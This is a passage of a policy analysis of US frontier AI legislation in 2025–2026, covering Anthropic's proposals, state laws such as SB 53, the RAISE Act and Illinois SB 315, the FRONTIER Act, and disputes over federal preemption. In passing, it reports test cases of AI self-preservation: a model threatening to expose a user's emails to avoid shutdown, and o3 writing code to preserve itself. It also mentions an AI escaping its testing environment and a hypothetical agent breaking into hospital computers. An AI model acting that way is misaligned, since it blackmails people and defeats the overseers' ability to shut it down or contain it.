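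Cimino also said the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. That is hard to reconcile with Politico's account, in which only Commerce could suspend a model. If Politico is right, the draft would have prevented a suspension like the one in June unless Commerce had first persuaded a judge. But if the draft works as Cimino described, the government could order another such suspension under its other powers, and Anthropic would have gained less protection than its critics supposed.

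He promised further proposals on evaluators, including ways to prevent evaluator shopping. He also said Anthropic would revise the language on state law and explore how the government might adjust the pace of AI development across the industry.

### The November principles

Amodei (2026) took up some of this on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out what he called an early outline for legislation. The outline covered risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on using AI to improve AI, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety.

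InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, gives more detail. Government bodies or licensed third parties would carry out the compulsory tests, which would partly meet Bullock's objection that the October draft did not require licences. Embedded evaluators would have about the same access as a company's own employees. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors.

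The government could also block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Unlike the October draft's test, this one would not require the government to show that a catastrophe was imminent. It could also apply before a model was finished. Much would still depend on who set the limits and whether a court had to approve each order, the questions that had divided Anthropic from its critics in October.

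Democrats were also due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they could push a bill through even if the White House was unenthusiastic. An offer that had looked like a concession to a Republican Congress in October might have been a poor opening bid now that Democrats were about to take over.

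Anthropic had begun to apply parts of the outline to itself. It was already working with embedded evaluators, and it had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. It also planned to try a 14-day waiting period before using a new model in research on later ones, at most a quarter of the period Amodei wanted the law to require. He argued against relying on voluntary steps like these because even one company backing out of its commitments would be enough to put the public at risk.

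## A federal standard in place of a freeze on state laws

Anthropic published its transparency framework on 7 July 2025, six days after the Senate voted to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The company had lobbied against the freeze and proposed a federal disclosure standard as a better way to get a single set of national rules. The proposal raised the question of what would happen to state laws once a federal standard existed. Anthropic's answers have shifted, and by October 2026 critics were accusing it of abandoning its own conditions.

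### The freeze in the House bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending package. One clause would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The clause covered far more than laws on frontier developers, since software that ranks job applicants or decides on loans is also an automated decision system. It created no federal rules to replace the state laws it would suspend.

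Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the freeze as the top priority for major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it too.

Anthropic opposed the clause. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 30 May 2025) cited two unnamed people who said the company had been lobbying members of Congress to vote against it. The administration feared that differing state laws would confuse the industry and slow it down while China was catching up, and its AI staff had come to see Anthropic as an obstacle. Anthropic declined to comment. Most technology companies were trying to win the new administration's favour at the time, so the lobbying probably lost Anthropic some goodwill.

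### Amodei's op-ed

Amodei set out the argument in a guest essay in the *New York Times* on 5 June. According to bitxnewss' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* (2025), he described a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless the operator cancelled a plan to shut it down. He added that in other tests, OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to preserve itself and Google's Gemini model came close to being able to help with cyberattacks. He compared such tests to the wind tunnel trials engineers use to find faults in an aircraft before it flies.

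The comparison supports disclosure, because wind tunnel results are of little use to anyone who cannot see them. It is weaker support for either states or Congress requiring that disclosure. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quoted two other arguments Amodei made on that question. He called a ten-year freeze "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that could fundamentally change the world within two years. He also wrote that, without a plan for federal action, the freeze would bring "the worst of both worlds", leaving states unable to act and the country with no national policy.

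The argument about speed applies to any long freeze on state laws, including one paired with a federal law that Congress cannot update quickly. The argument about the missing federal plan no longer applies once Congress passes one. Amodei addressed only the second argument when he asked the White House and Congress for a transparency standard "so that emerging risks are made clear to the American people".

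Until then, he wanted states to keep their laws narrow, focused on transparency and free of burdensome detail. He accepted that a federal standard could later supersede those laws, but the op-ed opposed freezing them without one.

The libertarian magazine Reason, in *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, interpreted Amodei as arguing that a patchwork of state rules was better than no regulation. It advised scepticism whenever the head of an established company asks for more regulation, and argued that Anthropic would face less competition if he got the regulation he wanted, which would harm innovation, security and consumers.

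The objection is weak against the federal standard, which would exempt small companies, but stronger against the patchwork of state laws. Anthropic was not campaigning for state laws on hiring or lending software, but it helped preserve them by helping to defeat the freeze. Large companies can afford to comply with those laws more easily than small ones.

### The Senate vote

On the day the op-ed appeared, the Senate Commerce Committee released its own version of the freeze. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority but can exclude provisions unrelated to federal spending. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that the committee tied the ten-year freeze to $500 million in new broadband money. The committee probably did so because of the limits on reconciliation, since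 the tie would have made the freeze a condition on a grant.

Much of the resistance came from Republicans. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that most Republican governors had signed a letter against the freeze, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about the freeze's effect on state laws protecting children's safety and privacy. She agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas that would have cut the freeze to five years and exempted certain laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. The deal collapsed during the final round of voting, and Blackburn and three other senators proposed striking the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

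The vote makes the opposition look broader than it was. Cruz must have been among the 99, though he had just been trying to save a shorter version of the freeze. Senators who wanted one national rule could drop the freeze from this bill and try again, and some soon did. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a second attempt, through that year's defence authorisation bill. The group's *280 state lawmakers urge opposition to AI law preemption in the NDAA* reports that the signatories of a letter against that attempt included 103 Republicans and came from 43 states.

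When Anthropic published its framework in July, Congress had already rejected the freeze on state laws that the company had been fighting. Anthropic offered the framework for use at the federal, state or international level. Because a state could adopt it as easily as Congress could, the framework could not settle how federal and state law should fit together, and Anthropic left that question to lawmakers.

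### Three designs and one state bill

In 2026, Utah considered HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. It used the same computing threshold as California's SB 53 and reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), those developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Developers would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

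HB 286 did not pass. Suppose it had, and a large developer then discovered that one of its agents had broken into a hospital's computers during a test.

Under the 2025 House clause, Utah could not have made the developer report the break-in, and no federal AI law would have required it because the clause set no federal rule. Utah could still have passed AI laws, but it could not have enforced them until the ten years ended.

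As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would replace some state rules with federal ones. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) adds that the bill's savings clauses, which list the state laws it leaves in place, protect rules on minors, on companies that deploy AI and on the people who use it. The developer in the example would report under the federal definition of an incident, and Utah would learn of the break-in only if federal officials passed the news on.

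With a federal floor, the developer might have to file two reports. Utah's rule would still apply where it protected the public better than the federal one, but not where it was weaker.

| HB 286 would require | Freeze, no federal rule | Federal rule that replaces state law | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Utah cannot enforce it, and nothing replaces it | Federal plan instead | Stands if more protective |
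| Incident report to Utah within 15 days | Utah cannot enforce it, and nothing replaces it | Federal report instead | Stands if more protective |
| Child protection plan for large chatbots | Utah cannot enforce it | Stands, because the bill exempts rules on minors | Stands |
| Right to sue for whistleblowers | Utah probably cannot enforce it | Probably stands, because it falls outside the three areas | Stands |

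The floor is the hardest of the three to apply because people can disagree about which law is "more protective." Suppose the federal law gave developers ten days to report an incident but covered only incidents that injured someone, while Utah's gave them fifteen days and covered any escape from a test. A court that compared the laws clause by clause might apply the federal deadline after an injury and Utah's rule otherwise. A court that compared them as wholes would have to choose one. Congress could reduce the problem by specifying how to compare the laws and who should do it.

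The design also affects what sort of federal law a company will support. If federal law replaces state law, a company that dislikes regulation gains most from a weak federal law. If federal law only sets a minimum, states can add to it, so a company that wants uniform rules has some reason to accept a federal law strong enough that few states will add to it.

### The case for one national rule

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies have to obey only the 131 that were enacted, about 12%. Albergotti put the 2024 totals at about 600 bills and 100 laws. If the two counts are comparable, the number of bills nearly doubled in a year while the number of new laws rose by about a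 third.

Hardly any of these laws concern frontier developers. When CCIA published its analysis in November 2025, California's SB 53 was the only enacted state law that did. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same two size thresholds, so the largest developers face three similar laws. The number of state laws is a much stronger argument for harmonising AI law in general than for displacing those three.

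CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, also estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. The figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. If preemption sped up adoption by only a tenth as much as Wagener assumes, and revenue fell in proportion, the extra tax revenue would be about $56 billion.

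The $561 billion estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind. Requiring a handful of developers to publish safety plans is unlikely to delay a hospital or a shop that wants to use AI, so very little of that amount could come from displacing SB 53.

Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a panel on 1 December 2026. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or storage of the information needed to do so. Conflicts like this are worse than extra paperwork because a company cannot resolve them by following the strictest law. States could also define AI products differently, and small firms might leave states where compliance was too hard.

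His example comes from online safety, though, and the frontier laws do not yet contain anything like it. A developer can usually satisfy three disclosure laws by publishing the fullest disclosure any of them requires.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won six more governorships in the midterm elections, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. They expect states may move faster than Congress. If several of those states went beyond SB 53 in different ways, the argument for a uniform standard would become stronger just as Democrats, who have largely resisted preemption, took control of Congress.

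### The case for leaving states free to act

States can point out that they have acted while Congress has not. At the December panel, Fiefia called them "laboratories of democracy" that give federal lawmakers examples to work from. The record on frontier AI partly supports his view. The FRONTIER Act uses SB 53's computing threshold, and Anthropic's draft bill took its figures for deaths and damage from California.

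In 2025 a group of parents whose children had died as a result of online harms asked senators to remove the freeze. PBS quoted one of them, a mother from Florida, who said that without federal action the freeze would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Her complaint was about consumer products, which Anthropic's proposed transparency standard for frontier models did not cover. A clause that blocked only state rules on catastrophic risk would still have left Florida free to regulate them.

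State lawmakers also worry about how courts will read a narrow clause. In June 2026, 203 of them, from 42 states, opposed a three-year freeze in a House draft and warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". A company facing a state law on chatbots for children could argue that the law actually regulates model development. Even if the company lost, the state would spend time and money defending the law. A savings clause reduces this risk, but companies could dispute its wording too.

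At the panel, Fiefia wanted states to keep regulating children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is close to the division Anthropic has proposed. The two differ mainly on timing, as Fiefia plans to bring his own bill back in the coming session because Congress has not yet acted.

### The White House's national standard

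After the Senate vote, Trump pursued the same goal without Congress. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state regimes, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. The Senate's 2025 version of the freeze had used broadband money in much the same way.

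An executive order cannot displace state law without a court or Congress. Alan Butler, executive director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. But pressure has changed or stopped AI legislation in at least two states without a court ruling or an act of Congress. Colorado rewrote its AI Act in May 2026 before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, died in the Senate.

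On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that again called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers welcomed its urgency. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it recommended banning state AI laws while urging Congress not to create new "open-ended" liability for harms to children. EPIC called it "light on protection".

Amodei and Trump both asked for a national standard, but the White House wanted one that required little of companies, and treated the removal of state laws as the main benefit. Amodei wanted the standard to require disclosure, and accepted the loss of state laws as a possible consequence. A federal law that preempted state laws and required almost nothing would give the White House much of what it wanted and leave the country close to the situation Amodei had warned about in his op-ed.

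### Anthropic's position before the draft bill

Anthropic has consistently preferred federal law. In October 2024 it called federal legislation the ideal and state regulation a backstop, because it feared that Congress would move too slowly. It supported SB 53 in September 2025 for the same reason, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic considered the bill a solid starting point for national rules. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published that December, Anthropic said it had "long advocated for a federal framework" but had backed the state law because developers should be open about how they manage AI risks.

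Anthropic's conditions for accepting a federal law that overrides state laws have become stricter. In June 2025 Amodei was willing to let a transparency standard supersede them. A year later Anthropic called on Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reported. The June 2026 framework specified that the federal regime had to be one that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework", which included independent evaluators and a power to block dangerous models. Without a strong federal law, states were to "retain full authority to legislate".

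Anthropic had good reason to ask for more in exchange for overriding state laws. In June 2025 no state had a frontier AI law, so a federal disclosure rule would have displaced almost no state law on the subject. By June 2026 California's law was in force, New York had passed one, and Illinois was about to follow. Amodei had also concluded by then that transparency alone was not enough.

### The clause in the October 2026 draft

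The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, the same three areas as in the FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim, the draft would displace SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Stanciuc reported that child-safety and civil-rights laws would remain in force.

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also stop states from suspending a model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, as quoted by thezvi, said it appeared to bar states from enforcing laws or court orders that "suspend the development, deployment, or internal use of an AI model" to prevent an imminent catastrophe. He considered this the most outrageous part, because state courts already have a general power to order a defendant to stop doing something dangerous.

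Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in an X post reproduced by thezvi that the draft preserved state common law on liability and resolved ambiguities in favour of the states. The reply does not fully answer Calvin's objection. Liability law usually makes a company pay after it has harmed someone, while a court order to stop can prevent the harm. Eight states are suing OpenAI and have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. As Calvin reads the draft, the states might still win damages but could not get that order on the basis of catastrophic risk.

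The June framework's size test leaves out some developers that California's law requires to publish a short report on each new model. If the draft uses that test and overrides state disclosure rules for every frontier developer, the developers left out would lose their state duties without gaining federal ones. Congress could prevent this by limiting preemption to developers the federal law covers.

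### The charge of inconsistency

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* said that the draft contradicted Anthropic's June statement about states keeping full authority, and AFP reported the two side by side. The comparison alone is weak evidence of a contradiction, because Anthropic had said that states should keep their authority *absent* a strong federal law, and the draft proposed a federal law.

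Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that by Anthropic's own standard, the draft bill should not preempt state law at all. He quoted the condition that a federal regime must meet or exceed the framework's strongest measures, and said the draft fell short of the framework. He also thought it was weaker than existing state laws in some areas, including internal use of models, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered.

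Bores's point about the framework is well supported, because the framework set a lower bar for blocking a model and suggested licensing evaluators. His comparison with state law is only partly supported, because the draft gives a federal court the power to halt a model's internal use and none of the three state laws does.

Cimino defended the draft using a different test. He wrote that since 2024 Anthropic had said Congress should override state law on AI safety only if it passed "a very strong federal standard". The op-ed had proposed less than that. He described the trade as a national policy "generally stronger and broader" than state provisions could achieve. A bill could meet that description and still fail the June test, which compared federal law with Anthropic's own strongest proposals. The change of comparison made the draft easier to defend, whether or not Cimino intended it to.

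He also compared the clause to preemption in nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. In both fields a federal agency must approve a reactor or device before anyone can use it, and the federal rules displace state ones partly because that approval exists. The draft has no approval stage, and it leaves the Commerce Department almost no power to update the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said anyone who preempts many state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

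Cimino was franker about the politics, writing that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing any law that did not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. Anthropic was offering preemption in exchange for their votes. Mowshowitz thought the timing made this worse, since a Republican Congress had only a few weeks left to pass such a deal. Supporters of lighter rules also objected. The Russian technology site iXBT reported that David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, warned that the lower threshold for frontier systems could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

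On 18 October Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it to match the June framework. He wanted to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model".

The first of these would be a real concession, because the draft had listed third-party evaluation among the subjects states could not regulate. The second is ambiguous. It might only let a state require developers to build a working off switch, not order them to use it, which is the power Calvin wanted. "Not precise enough" is also an odd description of a draft that appears to have explicitly barred state suspensions.

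The day after Cimino's promise, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the breadth of the clause but praised the access the draft gave evaluators, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). On 22 October, iXBT reported that Anthropic had not yet presented a final version. The bill still overrode state laws in the original three areas when Baker Botts described it on 5 November.

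### From replacement to floor in the FRONTIER Act

The House bill moved in the opposite direction. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant criticism over its three-year preemption of state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought it was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but his *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) argued that its sweeping preemption would make the country worse off overall unless Congress fixed it.

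The FRONTIER Act, which replaced that draft in July, limited preemption to the three areas in Section 9(b), but the word "new" in "new substantive obligations" leaves some doubt about whether it covers existing state laws. Hashim takes the clause to cover SB 53 and the other existing frontier laws. A state could argue that obligations it enacted before the federal law are not new, and that only later ones are void.

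On 19 November 2026, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a proposal that would turn the clause into floor preemption, which lets states keep more protective laws. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, so it was unclear who would decide which laws were more protective.

At the December panel Butler argued for something similar. He said Congress should find the strongest protections that states have enacted and match them, and let ordinary conflict preemption settle direct clashes. Schruers asked instead whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach or not". A federal floor would produce one only if states chose not to go further. In July, when the bill still displaced state law in the three areas, Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising it. CCIA was not among them, so the floor is unlikely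 to win the trade group over.

Trahan's version will have an easier time in the new House, where Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans. In the Senate, Democrats will hold 56 seats and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support a floor. Trump, who has urged Congress to supersede state AI rules, could also veto the bill. Some of the preemption Trahan removed may therefore return in the negotiations, perhaps with an expiry date or a narrower list of subjects.

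## How much of the proposal has reached state law and Congress

By the end of November 2026, three states had laws containing most of what Anthropic proposed in July 2025, while Congress had passed none of it. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first of the three, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments that gave the law its present form, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

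Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers have until 1 January 2028 to comply with the requirements for safety frameworks and outside audits.

The table compares these laws with Anthropic's proposal and with the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026. "Large" developers are those above each text's financial thresholds.

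| | Anthropic, July 2025 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act (House bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow a plan; no capability thresholds required | Large developers publish and follow a plan with thresholds, and explain material changes within 30 days | Large developers publish and follow a plan | Large developers publish and follow a plan, and update it every year | Large developers publish and follow a plan with thresholds that meets federal minimum requirements |
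| System card or transparency report | Summary of tests, results and safeguards at deployment | Basic report from every frontier developer; large ones add risk assessments | Report from every frontier developer, before or at deployment | As in California; a system card can serve | Report from every frontier developer, before or at deployment |
| False statements | Ban on lying about compliance with the plan | Ban covers compliance and catastrophic risk; good-faith exception | Closely follows California | As in California | Ban covers only particular filings |
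| Whistleblowers | Plan describes protections; otherwise existing law | New protection for safety staff; anonymous channel at large developers | No section of its own; general state law applies | New protection for safety staff; anonymous channel at large developers | None |
| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audits | None | None required | None required | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly for large developers; continuing assessment of very large ones |

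### The parts that match

The core of Anthropic's proposal was a public plan, a public report on each model and a ban on lying about the plan. All three state laws contain these and usually require more detail. California's ban on false statements also covers what a developer says about the dangers of its models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Illinois copied that ban and its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

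The duty to report on each model has changed least. Crowell & Moring notes that an Illinois developer can put the required information in a system card or model card, so a company that already publishes detailed cards has little extra to write. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's version applies to new and substantially modified frontier models, which is close to Anthropic's wording.

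The FRONTIER Act improves on that wording by defining deployment, which Anthropic had not done. Under the House text, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A public preview would normally count. If Google had trained Gemini 2.5 Pro with enough computing power for the bill to apply, its model card would have been about three weeks late, and the maximum penalty would have been roughly $21 million, at up to $1 million a day. A developer could delay publishing its report on a confidential release made for security reasons, but it would have to send the report to the Commerce Department immediately.

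### Where the laws go further

Incident reporting is the clearest addition, since the July 2025 proposal had none. If each text had covered the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it under California's deadline, but only until 23 July under the other texts. Illinois gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that puts lives at immediate risk, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule.

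Legislators also asked for information about models that only the developer's staff can use. Large developers in California must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois requires periodic summaries too, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require a summary at least every three months, unless the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security agreed on another schedule. These summaries go to officials in confidence, so the government, but not the public, would have learned something about a shelved model like GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI was using it internally.

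Illinois is the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework. An auditor would therefore fault a company that promised four weeks of outside testing and allowed two, but not the hypothetical developer whose whole plan was short quizzes on dangerous subjects, because that developer would have followed its plan.

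The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem at the largest companies. Besides undergoing the yearly compliance audit, they would have to retain a licensed body to judge whether the framework was good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator could reject the quizzes on that basis, but a very dangerous model could also pass if its benefits were large enough. Suppose an evaluator valued a model's benefits at $50 billion and the harm from a possible disaster at $1 trillion (both invented figures). The model would pass as long as the estimated chance of disaster was below 5%. Few people would accept odds like that for a nuclear power station, and nobody can estimate the benefits or the harm well.

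Unlike the three state laws, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could get a hearing within the department, but on most grounds it could not go to court until the order was final.

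### What the legislators left out

Anthropic wanted developers to certify publicly that they were following their plans, so that a false certificate would be an offence. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires a certificate. California's ban on false statements applies only if a company chooses to say something about its compliance, and a cautious company could say very little. This gap matters less because California also punishes developers for failing to follow their plans, whether or not they lied about it. Anthropic's outline also required the plan to name a responsible corporate officer. The House bill requires only internal governance practices, though an auditor would assess whether senior staff had enough authority.

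The FRONTIER Act has the larger omissions. It forbids a developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" in its report on a model, and it punishes false information in a company's registration with the government. It also forbids very large developers to misrepresent matters in their responses to outside assessments. But the bill has no general ban on lying about the safety framework, the central offence in Anthropic's 2025 proposal. A company would break the rule if it falsely claimed in a model report that outside biologists had tested the model, but not if it made the same claim in a blog post, although it might still be liable for failing to follow its plan.

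The bill has no whistleblower section either. Any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. An employee fired for reporting would have to rely on state law or another federal statute for protection. The Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill most of this gap, but Congress would have to pass both bills.

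State whistleblower protection is also uneven. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that covered employees in California can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. New York's frontier law gives workers no such right, so they depend on the state's general whistleblower statute.

### Similarity and influence

The resemblance between Anthropic's proposal and the state laws does not show that Anthropic wrote the laws. Anthropic supported SB 53 and in December 2025 described it as formalising practices "that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". If that is right, the proposal and the statute could be similar because both drew on the same company policies, which several developers had published by then.

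California's legislature also had other sources for SB 53. A committee analysis, California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists three organisations as the source of the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Encode's general counsel later attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill. The law's findings, in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), cite a report on frontier AI policy that the governor had commissioned. Senator Wiener's SB 1047 had already combined safety plans with whistleblower protection in 2024. The Assembly amended SB 53 into its final form on 5 September 2025, two months after Anthropic published its framework. The company therefore had time to influence the wording, but neither the timing nor its endorsement of the bill shows that it did.

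Any influence Anthropic had on New York's RAISE Act probably came through California. The New York legislature passed the original act in June 2025, before Anthropic's proposal appeared. Later amendments replaced much of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), though New York kept several provisions of its own.

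Illinois provides the best evidence that Anthropic shaped a statute. The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, reported that amendments to SB 315 addressed concerns from Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified what qualifications an auditor needed, what the audit should include and how to protect confidential company information. Lawmakers also made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law. The article does not attribute individual changes to any of the four, so Anthropic may have asked for only one of them. A company might want clearer audit rules to ensure good audits or to keep their cost down.

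These changes concerned audits, which Anthropic had left out of its 2025 proposal. The Illinois House passed the bill 110–0 on 27 May 2026, two weeks before Anthropic published a framework in which it asked for independent evaluators. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* says both Anthropic and OpenAI approved of the bill. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three similar state laws as a route to a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

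The FRONTIER Act draws mainly on state law. Its definition of catastrophic risk follows the one in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* almost word for word, including an exception for information available "from a source other than a foundation model". The licensed evaluators have a different origin. Fathom, a non-profit that says it takes no money from frontier laboratories, claims to have developed that model of independent verification and promoted it to policymakers. Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. None of the sponsors' statements when the bill was introduced mentioned Anthropic, although the company may well have commented on the earlier draft.

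Anthropic also seems to have borrowed some wording from California's SB 53. The company's June 2026 list of critical safety incidents is nearly the same as the one in that law, including the exception for tests designed to make a model deceive its developer.

### The FRONTIER Act, June to November 2026

Obernolte and Trahan published the bill's predecessor, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. They wanted comments before introducing it formally, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Roll Call reported that the draft came days after President Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

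According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), state legislators objected to the freeze on state laws in Trahan's plan. One of them, Michael Moore, a state senator from Trahan's own state of Massachusetts, warned that it could gut consumer protections there.

On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. The bill separates the frontier safety provisions from the larger package, limits the effect on state law and sorts developers into three tiers, with more duties for larger developers.

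A week after the Hugging Face breach became public, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican sponsoring the bill, referred to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment and argued that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Her Democratic colleague Suhas Subramanyam called the bill imperfect and only a first step.

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in early September. By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but the House had not voted on it.

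According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues describe, the revised version that Trahan outlined on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. That would give her a bill closer to what Democrats want, but she would lose the Republican partner who had made it bipartisan.

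### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord, and in early October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

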